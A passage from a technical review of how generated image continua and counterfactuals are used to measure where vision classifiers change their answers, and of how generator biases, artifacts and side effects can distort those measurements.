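The scale s controls the strength of the effect. Each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts has its own trained slider, which is applied only during the last 75% of the noise-removal steps to keep the layout much the same. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. The other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The benchmark has 192,168 images, made up of unshifted pictures and five levels of each shift, from s = 0.5 to s = 2.5.

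More than 40 classifiers took the test. For each starting picture, the failure point is the smallest scale at which the classifier gives a wrong answer:

s_fail = min{s : f(x(s)) ≠ c},

where c is the correct class. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased. In the cartoon style, many classifiers failed suddenly at about s = 1.5, perhaps because ImageNet has a class called "comic book".

The ranking of classifiers can change with severity. For the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) did better than the other architectures at low scales and worse at high ones. Rankings also change in the averages over all 14 shifts, as these accuracies show:

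| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92% | 91% | 88% | 84% | 77% |
| DeiT3-Base | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |

A test in which the shift is either present or absent can't show how the models' ranking changes with the size of the shift. ResNet-18 would be one point ahead of CLIP ViT-L/14 if "present" meant s = 1, but ten points behind if it meant s = 2.5.

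The scale s is only a rough measure of how much snow a picture shows. When Dünkel and colleagues raised it by 0.5, the shift, as measured by CLIP, became stronger in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at s = 1 and 84% at s = 2.5. A failure at s = 1 may therefore come from some other change in the picture.

Strong shifts can also produce out-of-class images, which no longer show their intended category. Dünkel and colleagues checked for this in a separate collection of snow and cartoon images, using classifiers to pass the easy ones and people to label the rest. At s = 2.5, 2,110 of 2,966 images (71%) still clearly showed their class, so a classifier that gives one of the others a different label hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

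The benchmark therefore includes an automatic filter that combines three similarity measures from CLIP with one from DINOv2 and removes an image if at least two of them flag it. The filter caught 88% of out-of-class images and wrongly removed 12% of good ones. An earlier type of filter, which uses only CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt, caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%. Many of the good images it removed were hard to classify, so classifiers looked more robust than they were. In a final check of 300 images from the benchmark, people found three that were out of class. A filter based on CLIP and DINOv2 may still favour classifiers built on those models, including the CLIP classifier in the table.

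Even the unshifted pictures differ from real ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of those generated with ordinary prompts. Dünkel and colleagues trained a new text embedding for each class on ImageNet photographs, which raised the figure to 74% and reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much two image collections differ, from 33.8 to 27.1. ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 80% of real validation photographs, but 91% of the filtered, unshifted pictures in the benchmark. The continuum therefore seems to start from pictures that are easier to classify than real ones.

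### Rendered objects

RichardWebster and colleagues' PsyPhy framework largely avoids out-of-class images by rendering 3D models. They took 40 objects that matched ImageNet classes and rendered each from 100,000 random views to choose a starting point, which was the view with the highest score for each network. They then rotated or shrank the object from that view in up to 200 steps to find where recognition failed.

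When objects shrank to 20% of their original size, all five networks fell to about 60% accuracy or lower in a two-choice matching task, although the shape was still easy to see. Rotation caused at most moderate dips in the same task, but it pushed accuracy below 20% at some angles when the networks had to choose among all 1,000 labels. The point at which a network "fails" therefore depends on the number of answers available as well as on the object.

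Each point on these curves comes from only 40 pictures, one per class, so its standard error can reach eight percentage points. RichardWebster and colleagues smoothed the curves over 15 neighbouring steps, which reduces the noise but also blurs any sudden failure. Rendering also requires a 3D model for every class, and Dünkel and colleagues note that weather such as snow is very hard to render.

### Crossings that belong to one set of weights

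A guided search can find a real label change that reveals little about how the network generally decides. To check for this, Bender and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first, starting from different random weights, and tested whether each counterfactual also changed the second network's label.

One of Bender and colleagues' classifiers had learned to recognise smiles from faces on which a small copyright tag often accompanied a smile. DiME, a search method based on a diffusion model, changed this classifier's answer for 88.5% of images, but only 12.4% of those counterfactuals also worked on a second network that imitated the classifier. The rest did cross the original classifier's boundary, but probably at small irregularities in it. Bender and colleagues' own method, SCE, searches with a smoothed imitation of the classifier. It changed 94% of answers, and all of its counterfactuals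 also worked on the second network. This test probably favours SCE, because SCE itself relies on an imitation.

They also built a dataset in which they knew every setting. Each picture shows a square on a plain background, and only the square's brightness, its horizontal and vertical position, and the background's brightness vary. The correct answer depends on the square, but during training the background's brightness varied with the square's, and the network learned to rely on the background.

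A good counterfactual for this network should therefore change the background. SCE's counterfactuals did so at 104% of the expected rate, compared with 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME. ACE also changed the network's answer for only 3.4% of pictures. DiME changed it for 32%, so it crossed the decision boundary for many pictures without ever identifying the main feature behind the network's decisions.

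This experiment comes closest to a test with a known answer, but it compares only counterfactual methods. None of these studies compares staircases, classification images and free sampling on the same network with a known boundary. The four-setting dataset would suit such a test well because 20 values per setting give 160,000 possible pictures, few enough for a network to classify them all. An experimenter could then count how many predictions each method requires to find the boundary and to reveal that the background matters.

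### How the methods do on the five tests

Continua locate boundaries much more precisely than random samples or counterfactual searches. Bisection reaches the crossing in a handful of predictions, while random samples rarely land near it and counterfactual searches give only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. Results from continua and random samples become more repeatable as seeds are added, because the standard error of the median crossing or failure rate shrinks. A counterfactual search may end at a different crossing if it starts from a different image, and more computation doesn't necessarily make the results agree.

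Random samples are probably valid more often than images from a continuum. A generator learned to produce ordinary ducks and rabbits, but the middle of a morph or the far end of a snow continuum may be unlike anything in its training data. Mimicry's ImageNet pictures and the 71% figure from CNS-Bench show that this can be a serious problem. None of these experiments measured how recognisable ordinary random samples from the same generator were, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

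There is almost no evidence on whether different generators find the boundary in the same place. Mimicry and Sinvad use different generators, but Weißl and colleagues compared the quality of the images the two produced, not where each one found the boundary.

Only CNS-Bench offers much evidence about real inputs, and the results are mixed. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of ten kinds of object, then tested it on real and generated bad weather. On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed near 95% up to s = 1.5 and then fell. On real photographs, it was 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog, lower than at any level of generated weather. They attribute the difference to noise, poor image quality and other problems in the real photographs. Fog was the hardest condition in both sets, but there were only 24 real photographs of it. Nobody checked whether classifiers that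 fail later on generated snow also do better in real snow.

An experimenter who doesn't know which directions matter can use random samples to choose them. Suppose a network misclassifies 3 of 300 random variations of a duck picture, and people confirm that all three still show a duck. The experimenter can then bisect the latent path from the original to each misclassified picture. This takes seven more predictions per path, or 21 in all, and shows how far along each path the network stops classifying the picture as a duck.

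## How can a generator's biases shift or create an apparent boundary?

Bisection can locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the scale, but it can't show how much of that position is due to the network and how much to the generator.

### Three parts of a PSE

For a network n and a generator g, write

PSE(n, g) = 0.5 + N(n) + G(g) + I(n, g).

N, the network effect, is how far the network's PSE lies from the midpoint on average over many generators. G, the generator effect, is the shift that one generator gives to every network. I, the interaction, is an extra shift specific to this pair of network and generator. By definition, G averages to zero over generators, and I averages to zero over both generators and networks.

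One generator is not enough to determine the network effect, N. ResNet-50's PSE of 0.42 in the duck–rabbit series fits equally well with a network effect of −0.08 and an unbiased generator, or an unbiased network and a generator effect, G, of −0.08. Testing more networks or seeds would not separate the two effects, because adding 0.05 to G and subtracting 0.05 from every network's N would leave all the measured PSEs the same.

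Comparing two networks, A and B, on the same pictures removes G:

PSE(A, g) − PSE(B, g) = [N(A) − N(B)] + [I(A, g) − I(B, g)].

The interaction remains, and it can account for the whole difference. For example, the earlier classifier gives a picture's surface three times the weight of its outline, and a second classifier could have those weights reversed. Both classifiers' PSEs would depend on whether the generator changes the surface or the outline first.

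| What the generator changes first | Surface classifier | Outline classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outline | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Averaged over the three generators, both classifiers have a PSE of 0.50, so neither is biased toward "rabbit" overall. An experimenter with only the fur-first generator would still find a gap between their PSEs of a third of the scale, and one with only the outline-first generator would find the same gap in the opposite direction. Both gaps come from a real difference in how the classifiers weigh features.

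The duck–rabbit data show a similar pattern if we treat each guidance scale as a separate generator. Hu and colleagues found that AlexNet's PSE rose from 0.362 at a guidance scale of 2.5 to 0.464 at 15, while that of the transformer ViT-B/16 rose only from 0.427 to 0.445. Over these two settings, the network effects are −0.087 for AlexNet and −0.064 for ViT-B/16, the generator effect is ±0.030, and the interaction is ±0.021. The interaction shifts the gap between the networks by 0.042 at each setting, in opposite directions. This shift is larger than the 0.023 difference between the network effects, so the order of the two networks reverses.

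The reversal is uncertain because the two networks' intervals overlap at 15. If the gap did not reverse, unevenly spaced steps could explain why it changed, since relabelling the steps can shrink a gap but cannot reverse it.

### Mixtures that favour one concept

If "rabbit" dominates a mixed prompt, a picture at a = 0.4 may already look half rabbit. This moves every observer's PSE, including people's, toward the duck end. In the duck–rabbit series, people's PSEs were within about 0.03 of the midpoint, so any dominance that people could see was small.

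Which concept dominates a blended image depends on the mixing method. Olearo and colleagues point out that averaging two prompt embeddings gives the same result in either order, but that their other three methods often give notably different images when the order changes. With single-word prompts, swapping the order can reverse which concept supplies the main structure.

Averaging two concepts can still favour one of them if the generator responds to it more strongly. In the noun-mixing experiment by Matsuhira and colleagues, an even mixture produced the first concept in at least two of ten images for 95% of pairs, and the second concept that often for 91%. These similar rates are weak evidence that any one pair was balanced. The pairs were random, so a strong noun was as likely to come first as second, and its dominance would cancel out in the average.

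### Features that change together

A generator may change more than the experimenter intended. Suppose the intended change supplies evidence a for "rabbit", and the generator also adds grass in the amount ka. If a network gives grass a weight s and answers "rabbit" once the total evidence reaches 0.5, then

PSE = 0.5 / (1 + sk).

With k = 0.5, the PSE is 0.50 for a network that ignores grass, 0.40 for one that treats grass as evidence for "rabbit" (s = 0.5), and 0.67 for one that treats it as evidence for "duck" (s = −0.5). The side effect shifts each network's PSE according to how that network uses grass, so much of the shift is an interaction between the generator and the network.

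Good evidence shows that such side effects occur. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes a face generator in which ageing also changed hair colour and make-up also changed hairstyle. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that shortening the hair with StyleGAN2 also made faces look more masculine. They removed most of this effect by choosing a direction in latent space at right angles to those for other attributes. The generator still sometimes added a beard when they lengthened a man's hair, and it tended to add earrings when they changed a dark-skinned man into a woman.

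In *CounterFace* (2024), people judged whether edited faces still showed the same person, whether the intended change had occurred and whether anything else had changed. Even after automatic filtering, at most 84% of the pairs met the requirements.

The most detailed measurements come from medical imaging. *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, by Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, examines a generator that redraws a patient's chest X-ray with a different sex, race or disease status. Its causal model treats these three attributes as independent, so changing the sex should leave the disease unchanged. Xia and colleagues tested this with a disease classifier trained on real X-rays. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased patient's image higher than a random healthy patient's, was 94.2% on real X-rays but 97.8% after the generator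 had changed the patients' sex. The generator had made healthy patients look healthier and diseased patients look more diseased, which the paper calls attribute amplification.

The cause was a stage of the generator's training intended to make the edits effective. The standard procedure rewarded the generator whenever a classifier recognised the correct label for each attribute, including those meant to stay fixed. If the classifier gave a mild case of disease a probability of 0.65, the training pushed that probability toward 1. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues instead used the original probability, 0.65 in this example, as the target for unchanged attributes, and the AUC after a change of sex fell to 94.5%.

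On a continuum from male to female, this kind of amplification might not change a disease classifier's average score, because the scores for healthy and diseased patients move in opposite directions. But it would make the classifier look more confident at one end, as though its confidence depended on the patient's sex.

The guidance scale can also cause amplification. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain that standard guidance strengthens every attribute in the generator's instructions, not only the one the experimenter changed. When they changed "male" to "female" at high guidance, faces also smiled more. When they added a smile, one face looked older and acquired glasses. On chest X-rays, changing the sex with standard guidance raised the AUC by 10.7 points for attributes that should have stayed fixed. Giving those attributes a separate,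 weaker guidance scale reduced the rise to 0.6 points.

These AUCs come from classifiers, which may also rely on shortcuts. *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* calls such classifiers "pseudo-oracles" and considers them one of the most practical options for real data, because measures of similarity to the original image often favour edits that change almost nothing. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) still lists unintended changes as an unresolved problem.

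A generator can also build stereotypes into its pictures. *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the generator FLUX to draw people of different identities doing everyday activities, put the pictures side by side in pairs, and asked vision-language models which person was having difficulty. The models often chose older people. If FLUX drew older people in more strained postures, the models may have described the pictures correctly. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody has measured the postures. People checked 10% of the individual pictures for the right identity, the right activity and the absence of ambiguous features, but this doesn't settle whether posture differed between identities.

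### Jumps between typical pictures

Some generators jump from one typical picture to another. Suppose a picture is 20% rabbit just below a = 0.42 and 90% rabbit just above it. Three networks whose boundaries lie at 30%, 50% and 80% rabbit will all change their answer at 0.42, so they will seem to have the same very sharp boundary. People would change their answer there too, so a jump in the generator can also produce close agreement between people and networks.

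Several studies have observed such jumps in the images themselves. *AID* (2024) reports that mixing text embeddings produces uneven transitions. *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending* (2026) attributes abrupt transitions to prompts whose parts do not correspond, and matching the parts makes the series smoother. *Versatile Transition Generation with Image-to-Video Diffusion* (2025) describes the same problem in video, where a model given a single caption switches between two different objects without any hybrid frames.

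The effect on the slope of a network's psychometric function follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies measured such a function. If the generator's output jumps at one step, very different networks should change their answers at that step for the same seed. Pooling seeds hides this pattern if the jump comes at a different step for each seed.

### Middle pictures that show neither class

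Because p_rabbit leaves out all other labels, a smeared picture with a probability of 0.02 for "duck" and 0.03 for "rabbit" still counts as 60% rabbit. A second network might reverse the two probabilities, giving 40%. The resulting PSEs could differ in either direction, and we could learn almost nothing from them about how either network tells ducks from rabbits. A low total probability for the two classes near the crossing is a sign of this problem.

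Such pictures are common in some settings. In Mimicry's ImageNet images, people recognised one of the two intended classes in only a quarter of their judgements. No study appears to have measured how far such pictures move a PSE, so that part of the mechanism is still a hypothesis.

### Artifacts

Artifacts can bias a PSE even when the picture still shows a recognisable animal. Yang and colleagues found that plain interpolation between the latent states of two photographs caused severe artifacts in the intermediate images. Pictures near the PSE can therefore contain artifacts even when the endpoints are clean. If a network responds to a smeared texture as it does to fur, its classification will switch to "rabbit" too early in the continuum.

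*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) provides direct evidence that image quality can shift networks' scores in opposite directions. It tested four networks that score the quality or appeal of a picture: LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Blurring 210 photographs of faces lowered LAION-Aesthetics scores, but strong blur raised PickScore scores. A generator that blurs the pictures in the middle of a continuum would therefore affect these two networks differently, and comparing them on the same pictures would not cancel the bias.

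Xu also stretched and squeezed the torsos in 54 generated pictures. Three of the four scorers rated the unaltered version highest, which Xu attributes to the distortion rather than to body width. Scores fell as the distortion grew (a correlation of −0.40) and had almost no correlation with measured width. However, the width measure hardly responded to the stretching, so it could not have revealed an effect of width. The experiment shows that altered pictures score lower, but not whether distortion or body width is the cause.

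### Missing combinations

A network may look robust only because the generator never produces the images that the network would misclassify, such as a duck with fur, and the psychometric function does not show that these images are missing.

Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that StyleGAN2 tended to produce faces that looked white, and they had to steer it toward other faces. They say that no tools yet exist to estimate which combinations of attributes a generator can and cannot produce. The claim that missing combinations affect a measured boundary therefore rests on argument rather than measurement.

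### Shared data and shared encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets its prompt embeddings from CLIP, so CLIP determines what counts as an even mixture of "duck" and "rabbit". A classifier built on CLIP might therefore place its boundary near 0.5 and seem less biased than an unrelated classifier. The same could happen if the classifier and the generator were trained on the same images. This advantage would depend on the pairing of generator and classifier, so comparing classifiers on the same stimuli would not remove it. No study described here isolates this effect.

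### An audit of image-preference scorers

Developers use networks like LAION-Aesthetics to filter training data for image generators and to pick the best of several generated pictures. If such a network gives higher scores to one skin tone, it can change who appears in the generated pictures. Xu tested for this bias with both generated and real faces and got different results.

Xu generated 54 faces with Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of three scenes, three seeds and six skin tones, and took 210 photographs of real faces from FairFace, a public collection of labelled faces. Xu then made seven versions of each face by changing only the lightness of the skin, by −15, −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 or 15 units. This produced 378 pictures from the generated faces and 1,470 from the photographs.

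Asymmetry measures whether a scorer favours the lighter or the darker versions. The selection shift is the difference in skin tone, in degrees on a standard skin-tone scale, between the scorer's pick of the best of four pictures and a random pick. For both measures, negative values mean darker. Asterisks mark results that differ significantly from zero after Xu's correction for multiple tests.

| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated | Asymmetry, real | Selection shift, generated | Selection shift, real |
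|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211* | +0.032* | −26.1°* | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2°* | −3.2°* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027* | +0.0022* | −14.3°* | +4.3°* |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

(The scorers use different units, so the asymmetries cannot be compared between rows.)

On generated faces alone, LAION-Aesthetics seems to have a strong preference for darker skin. On photographs, the asymmetry was much smaller and reversed, and the selection shift disappeared. LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave the unaltered photographs the highest scores, and either lightening or darkening the skin lowered the scores, which Xu calls a fidelity preference. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered them by about as much, so the penalty on photographs was not specific to skin.

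Xu is careful not to overstate how general the reversal is. Only four of the 12 results (three measures for each of the four scorers) were significant in both sets with opposite signs. Three of those came from HPSv2, two of them tiny. Xu therefore concludes that results from generated faces did not transfer to real ones, which the data support for LAION-Aesthetics and HPSv2.

PickScore's results may have transferred from generated faces to photographs better than they seem to. One unit of lightness changed the measured skin tone by 3.35° on generated faces but by 2.05° on photographs. If each group of four candidates consisted of versions of the same face, PickScore's shifts of −5.2° on generated faces and −3.2° on photographs both correspond to about 1.6 units of lightness. LAION-Aesthetics' results still differ after the same conversion, at 7.8 units on generated faces and 0.1 on photographs.

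Xu's explanation for the failure is much weaker than the finding. Xu writes the observed difference in score as the effect of skin tone plus a confound from composition and rendering, and argues that Stable Diffusion XL draws people of different skin tones with different lighting and composition. That could bias a comparison between separately generated faces. But the asymmetry of −0.211 comes from changing the lightness within a finished picture, so composition and lighting were the same in all seven versions. When Xu did compare separately generated faces, where the confound could operate, skin tone and score were not significantly related.

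The starting pictures could differ in other ways. Suppose a scorer's rating falls with the square of the distance from some ideal lightness, and a picture starts d units above that ideal. The score after lightening by t units, minus the score after darkening by t, is

−(d + t)² + (d − t)² = −4dt.

The same scorer would then give higher scores for darkening pictures that start too light and for lightening pictures that start too dark. If Stable Diffusion XL's faces were lighter than the ideal and the photographs slightly darker than it, the sign would flip without any difference in how the generator treats skin tones. Scene, framing and sharpness could matter too. Xu did not repeat the background test on the generated faces, so LAION-Aesthetics may have given higher scores to darker pictures in general within that set.

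The study also used one generator and one collection of photographs. The 54 generated faces share only nine combinations of scene and seed, so treating them as independent probably makes the intervals too narrow.

A shared encoder might also explain the selection of darker faces, but this is untested. LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and HPSv2 all use CLIP to process pictures, and all three selected darker generated faces. ImageReward, which uses a different encoder, did not. One scorer without CLIP is too few to tell whether the encoder is responsible.

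### Real photographs have correlated features too

Collections of photographs can be biased too. An earlier study had tested commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa and found by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues reproduced this pattern with two ResNet-50 networks they had trained to classify gender. But the portraits included very few men with long hair and almost no light-skinned women with short hair. Skin colour and hair length varied together, so errors due to short hair could look like errors due to dark skin.

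To separate the two, they generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, each set covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated each face on these and other attributes, and the analysis used their ratings instead of the generator's settings. They removed children and unclear or unrealistic pictures, which left 5,335 faces. Hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender all had significant effects on the errors, while skin colour had a negligible effect.

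The results from the generated faces could still be wrong. The earrings that StyleGAN2 added to dark-skinned women may have helped the classifiers recognise them as women, which would hide an effect of skin colour. Nobody had rated the earrings, so the analysis couldn't correct for them. Similarly, the added beards may explain why men with longer hair were not misclassified more often.

If photographs represent the people a classifier will be used on, their correlations help give a fair estimate of its error rate on those people, whatever causes the errors. A generator's side effects don't have this use. To find the cause of the errors, an experimenter has to deal with correlated features in both photographs and generated images.

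### Comparisons that survive a biased generator

A biased generator can still support a comparison between networks if its bias affects them equally. Uneven spacing never changes which of two networks has the higher PSE on the same pictures, because correcting it only relabels the steps. A side effect such as grass doesn't distort the comparison either if both networks give grass the same weight relative to the intended features. The generated pictures in CNS-Bench were easier to classify than photographs, but the classifiers' ranking need not change if the pictures were easier for all of them by a similar amount.

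Jumps in a series mostly hide differences between networks, because two networks may change their answers at the same step even though their boundaries are far apart. If they change at different steps, the difference is real, since they give different answers to the pictures between those steps.

Comparisons between networks are least reliable when only one network responds to an artifact or side effect, or when only one is related to the generator. In Xu's audit, HPSv2 and PickScore scored the same pictures within each set, but their ranking reversed between generated faces and photographs. On generated faces, HPSv2 shifted selection toward darker skin more than PickScore did (−14.3° against −5.2°). On photographs, PickScore shifted it toward darker skin and HPSv2 toward lighter skin.

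The decomposition also indicates how large a gap between two networks must be to show that their network effects differ. If the interaction can shift each network by at most 0.021, as it did for AlexNet and ViT-B/16 over two guidance scales, two networks with equal network effects can differ by up to 0.042. The gap of 0.065 at a guidance scale of 2.5 exceeds this limit, but the gap of 0.019 at 15 does not. An unrelated generator could produce larger interactions, and data from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone cannot establish a limit for those.

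## Which checks separate the network's boundary from the generator's effects?

Each check varies one part of an experiment and misses biases in the parts it keeps fixed. Changing the seed keeps the same generator, and switching generators may keep the same prompts and answer options. A study therefore needs several checks that vary different parts.

### Several networks on several generators

A crossed design tests every network on the pictures from every generator. The PSEs below are invented.

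| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Network B | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Network A switches to "rabbit" 0.06 earlier than network B on generator 1 and 0.04 later on generator 2. In the decomposition from the previous section, the network effects are −0.04 and −0.03, the generator effect is ±0.035 and the interaction is ±0.025.

The averages in the last column mean little because the two generators' steps are not on the same scale. The reversal is more trustworthy because relabelling the steps can't remove it.

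Agreement between two generators is weak evidence. If the order of two networks were a coin toss for each new generator, k generators would all agree with probability 2^(1−k), which is 1/2 for two generators, 1/16 for five and 1/32 for six. Adding seeds, or generators closely related to one already in the study, doesn't lower these probabilities.

A crossed design detects generator effects and interactions, but it misses any bias that all the generators share. If they all add fur before long ears, a network that relies on texture will switch early on all of them, and the analysis will count this as a network effect. It is better to pair a diffusion model with a rendering program than with another diffusion model, because the rendering program was not trained on photographs.

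*Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) uses a crossed design for a different question, whether detectors of synthetic faces are biased. It tests several detectors on pictures from both StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and checks each facial attribute separately. This took 250 statistical tests, so the analysis corrects for their number. Without this correction, a 5% threshold would produce about 12 false findings by chance.

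### VIGNETTE's second generator

In VIGNETTE, Raj and colleagues asked vision-language models to choose between two generated people, for example, "Who should I hire as a cook?" To check whether the results depended on the image generator, FLUX, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make 100 more pairs of people cooking. They gave these to three open models and to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The models again chose people labelled Chinese, Russian or obese less often than others, and people labelled Hispanic or Pakistani more often. Raj and colleagues conclude that the biases are not artifacts of one generator, and a quirk of FLUX alone is unlikely to explain the repeated patterns. But 100 pairs contain at most 200 people, so if the sample covered 50 identities, each would appear about four times. Raj and colleagues also describe the agreement only in words and give no correlation between the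 two sets. At least one result seems to have changed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed about Argentinians in the FLUX pictures, but both seldom chose them in the new ones.

Repeating the test with a second generator may not expose biases that both generators share. Both probably learned from large collections of web images, and both generated pictures of the same identities doing the same activity. If both showed Russian cooks in darker kitchens, a model that favours bright kitchens would seem biased against Russians both times. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the generators' effects from the models' behaviour. Google makes the second generator and one of the tested models, so those two may also share training data.

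The wording of the answers also stayed fixed. The options named the two identities, so a model could have chosen "Hispanic" over "Russian" without using the picture, and any generator would then give the same result. In a separate test, Raj and colleagues replaced the names with "the left person" and "the right person". Many identities kept similar selection rates, but several changed a lot. Some of those changes may come from models confusing left and right. Using the same answer options with a blank or shuffled picture would show how much of each preference comes from the words.

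### Can a detector tell real images from generated ones?

If a generator leaves artifacts, another network may learn to recognise its pictures. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, tested for this with a diffusion model that changes the self-reported race associated with a chest X-ray. They wanted to know whether diagnostic networks change their answers when only race changes.

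The test for each pair of source and target groups used 2,500 real X-rays from the target group and 2,500 generated ones, all from healthy patients. A ResNet-101 learned to tell real from generated X-rays on 80% of the images, with 10% kept for validation and 10% for testing. Its test AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.51 to 0.52 when the source and target groups were the same, and 0.54 to 0.58 when the generator had converted X-rays from one group to another.

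With 250 real and 250 generated test images, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.026, so the same-group results are consistent with guessing. The six cross-group results are all above 0.5 and average 0.56, which suggests that the conversions left a faint trace. Ma and colleagues attribute it to leftover features of the source group. The cross-group results matter more for the bias test, which depends on converted images.

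Chance-level detection still wouldn't prove that only race had changed. The detector compares two collections of images, while the bias test requires each X-ray to match its own converted version in everything except race. If a generator discarded the original X-ray and returned a random real one from the target group, no detector could do better than chance, yet the heart, lungs, age and bone structure would all have changed. A less extreme generator could make some patients look older and others younger while keeping the overall mix of ages realistic.

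A detector can also miss real differences, so a result of "undetectable" holds only for the detector and generator tested. Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, trained 17 networks to separate photographs from the output of three generators. The networks were 97% to 99.9% accurate on new images from those generators, but 79% to 96% accurate on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which was left out of training.

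If a detector can tell two sets of files apart, that doesn't show that the differences it found affect the network under test. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) notes that forensic classifiers often rely on compression and resolution. A detector could reach an AUC of 0.99 because one set of files was more heavily compressed, even if compression had no effect on the network.

Human experts don't settle whether generated images are realistic. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists who made a choice identified the synthetic X-ray 50.4% of the time, but 80% of the time for one type of image. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists who pooled their votes were right 96.7% of the time. The studies used different images and tasks, so both results can be correct.

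### Did anything else change?

More direct checks compare each picture with its edited version. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) calls the goal minimality, meaning that the two should differ only in the intended attribute. Let F(x, a, b) be the generator's attempt to change picture x from attribute a to attribute b. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives two measures:

- the null edit, |x − F(x, a, a)|, which should be zero because the generator had nothing to change;
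- the round trip, |x − F(F(x, a, b), b, a)|, which should be zero because the second edit undoes the first.

The null edit detects damage from encoding and redrawing a picture. The round trip detects information that the generator loses when it makes an edit and then reverses it. Neither detects a side effect that the reverse edit completely removes. If a generator adds a beard when it lengthens the hair and removes the beard when it shortens the hair again, both measures can be zero.

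Separate predictors can be used to check for such side effects. Xia and colleagues used them to find that changing the disease finding on a chest X-ray also shifted features linked to race and sex. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) likewise checks whether attributes that should stay fixed do. Its checks can be more exact on Morpho-MNIST digits because the process that produced those data is known, unlike the process behind real X-rays. Predictors can only detect changes in the attributes that researchers chose to measure.

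### Screening, layout and purple bananas

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) built several controls into the stimuli for *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*. A diffusion classifier tries a prompt for each possible label and chooses the label whose prompt best helps a diffusion model predict the noise added to the picture. The researchers asked whether such classifiers attach a colour to the wrong object. Given a strawberry and a banana, for example, a classifier might prefer "a yellow strawberry and another object" to "a red strawberry and another object".

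In one study, researchers used DALL-E 3 to generate single objects, looked at every picture, and discarded any that had poor quality or lacked the intended attribute. A program then placed two objects side by side. Screening protects against wrong labels, and composing the scenes with code prevents the generator from producing layouts that favour one answer. But screening depends on what people notice, and it may remove unusual objects that would have been hard to classify. Composing the scenes with code also can't remove differences in texture or lighting within each object.

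One control used unnatural colours, such as purple bananas. The table shows how often each classifier chose the correct colour and how often it chose the other object's colour.

| Classifier | Natural: correct | Natural: other object's | Unnatural: correct | Unnatural: other object's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 21% | 64% | 62% | 34% |
| OpenCLIP | 11% | 87% | 62% | 36% |

Fathi and colleagues argue that if a hidden signature of the generator had caused the error, the error should have remained for the unnatural pictures, which would also contain that signature. They attribute the error to learned associations between objects and their usual colours.

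That explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed the source of the pictures as well as the colours. The natural-colour pictures were real ones from an earlier study, while the unnatural ones came from DALL-E 3. The diffusion classifier recognised the colour of a single object in 78% of the natural pictures and 100% of the unnatural ones, so the generated set may have been clearer. Generating strawberries and bananas in their usual colours with DALL-E 3 would separate the two explanations.

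The error appeared in real pictures, which is stronger evidence that DALL-E 3 did not cause it, at least for colour. Fathi and colleagues extend the conclusion to shape, size, material and other attributes, but for these they used only generated pictures and tested no unusual versions.

### Planting a boundary

In a planted-boundary test, the experimenter replaces the network with a simulated one whose rule is known, and runs the whole method on it. If the rule is "answer 'rabbit' when the ears are longer than 60 pixels", the experimenter can measure the ears in every picture to find where the answer should change. An estimate far from that point means something is wrong with the staircase, the curve fit or another part of the analysis.

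A classification rule that ignores the animals can test whether the generator also changes the background. For example, a simulated network could receive only a thin border around each picture and label the picture "rabbit" when the border is mostly green. If the background is stable along a duck–rabbit continuum, the share of "rabbit" labels should stay flat. If the share rises from 10% to 90%, the generator is adding grass along with the rabbit, and a real network's PSE may partly reflect the grass.

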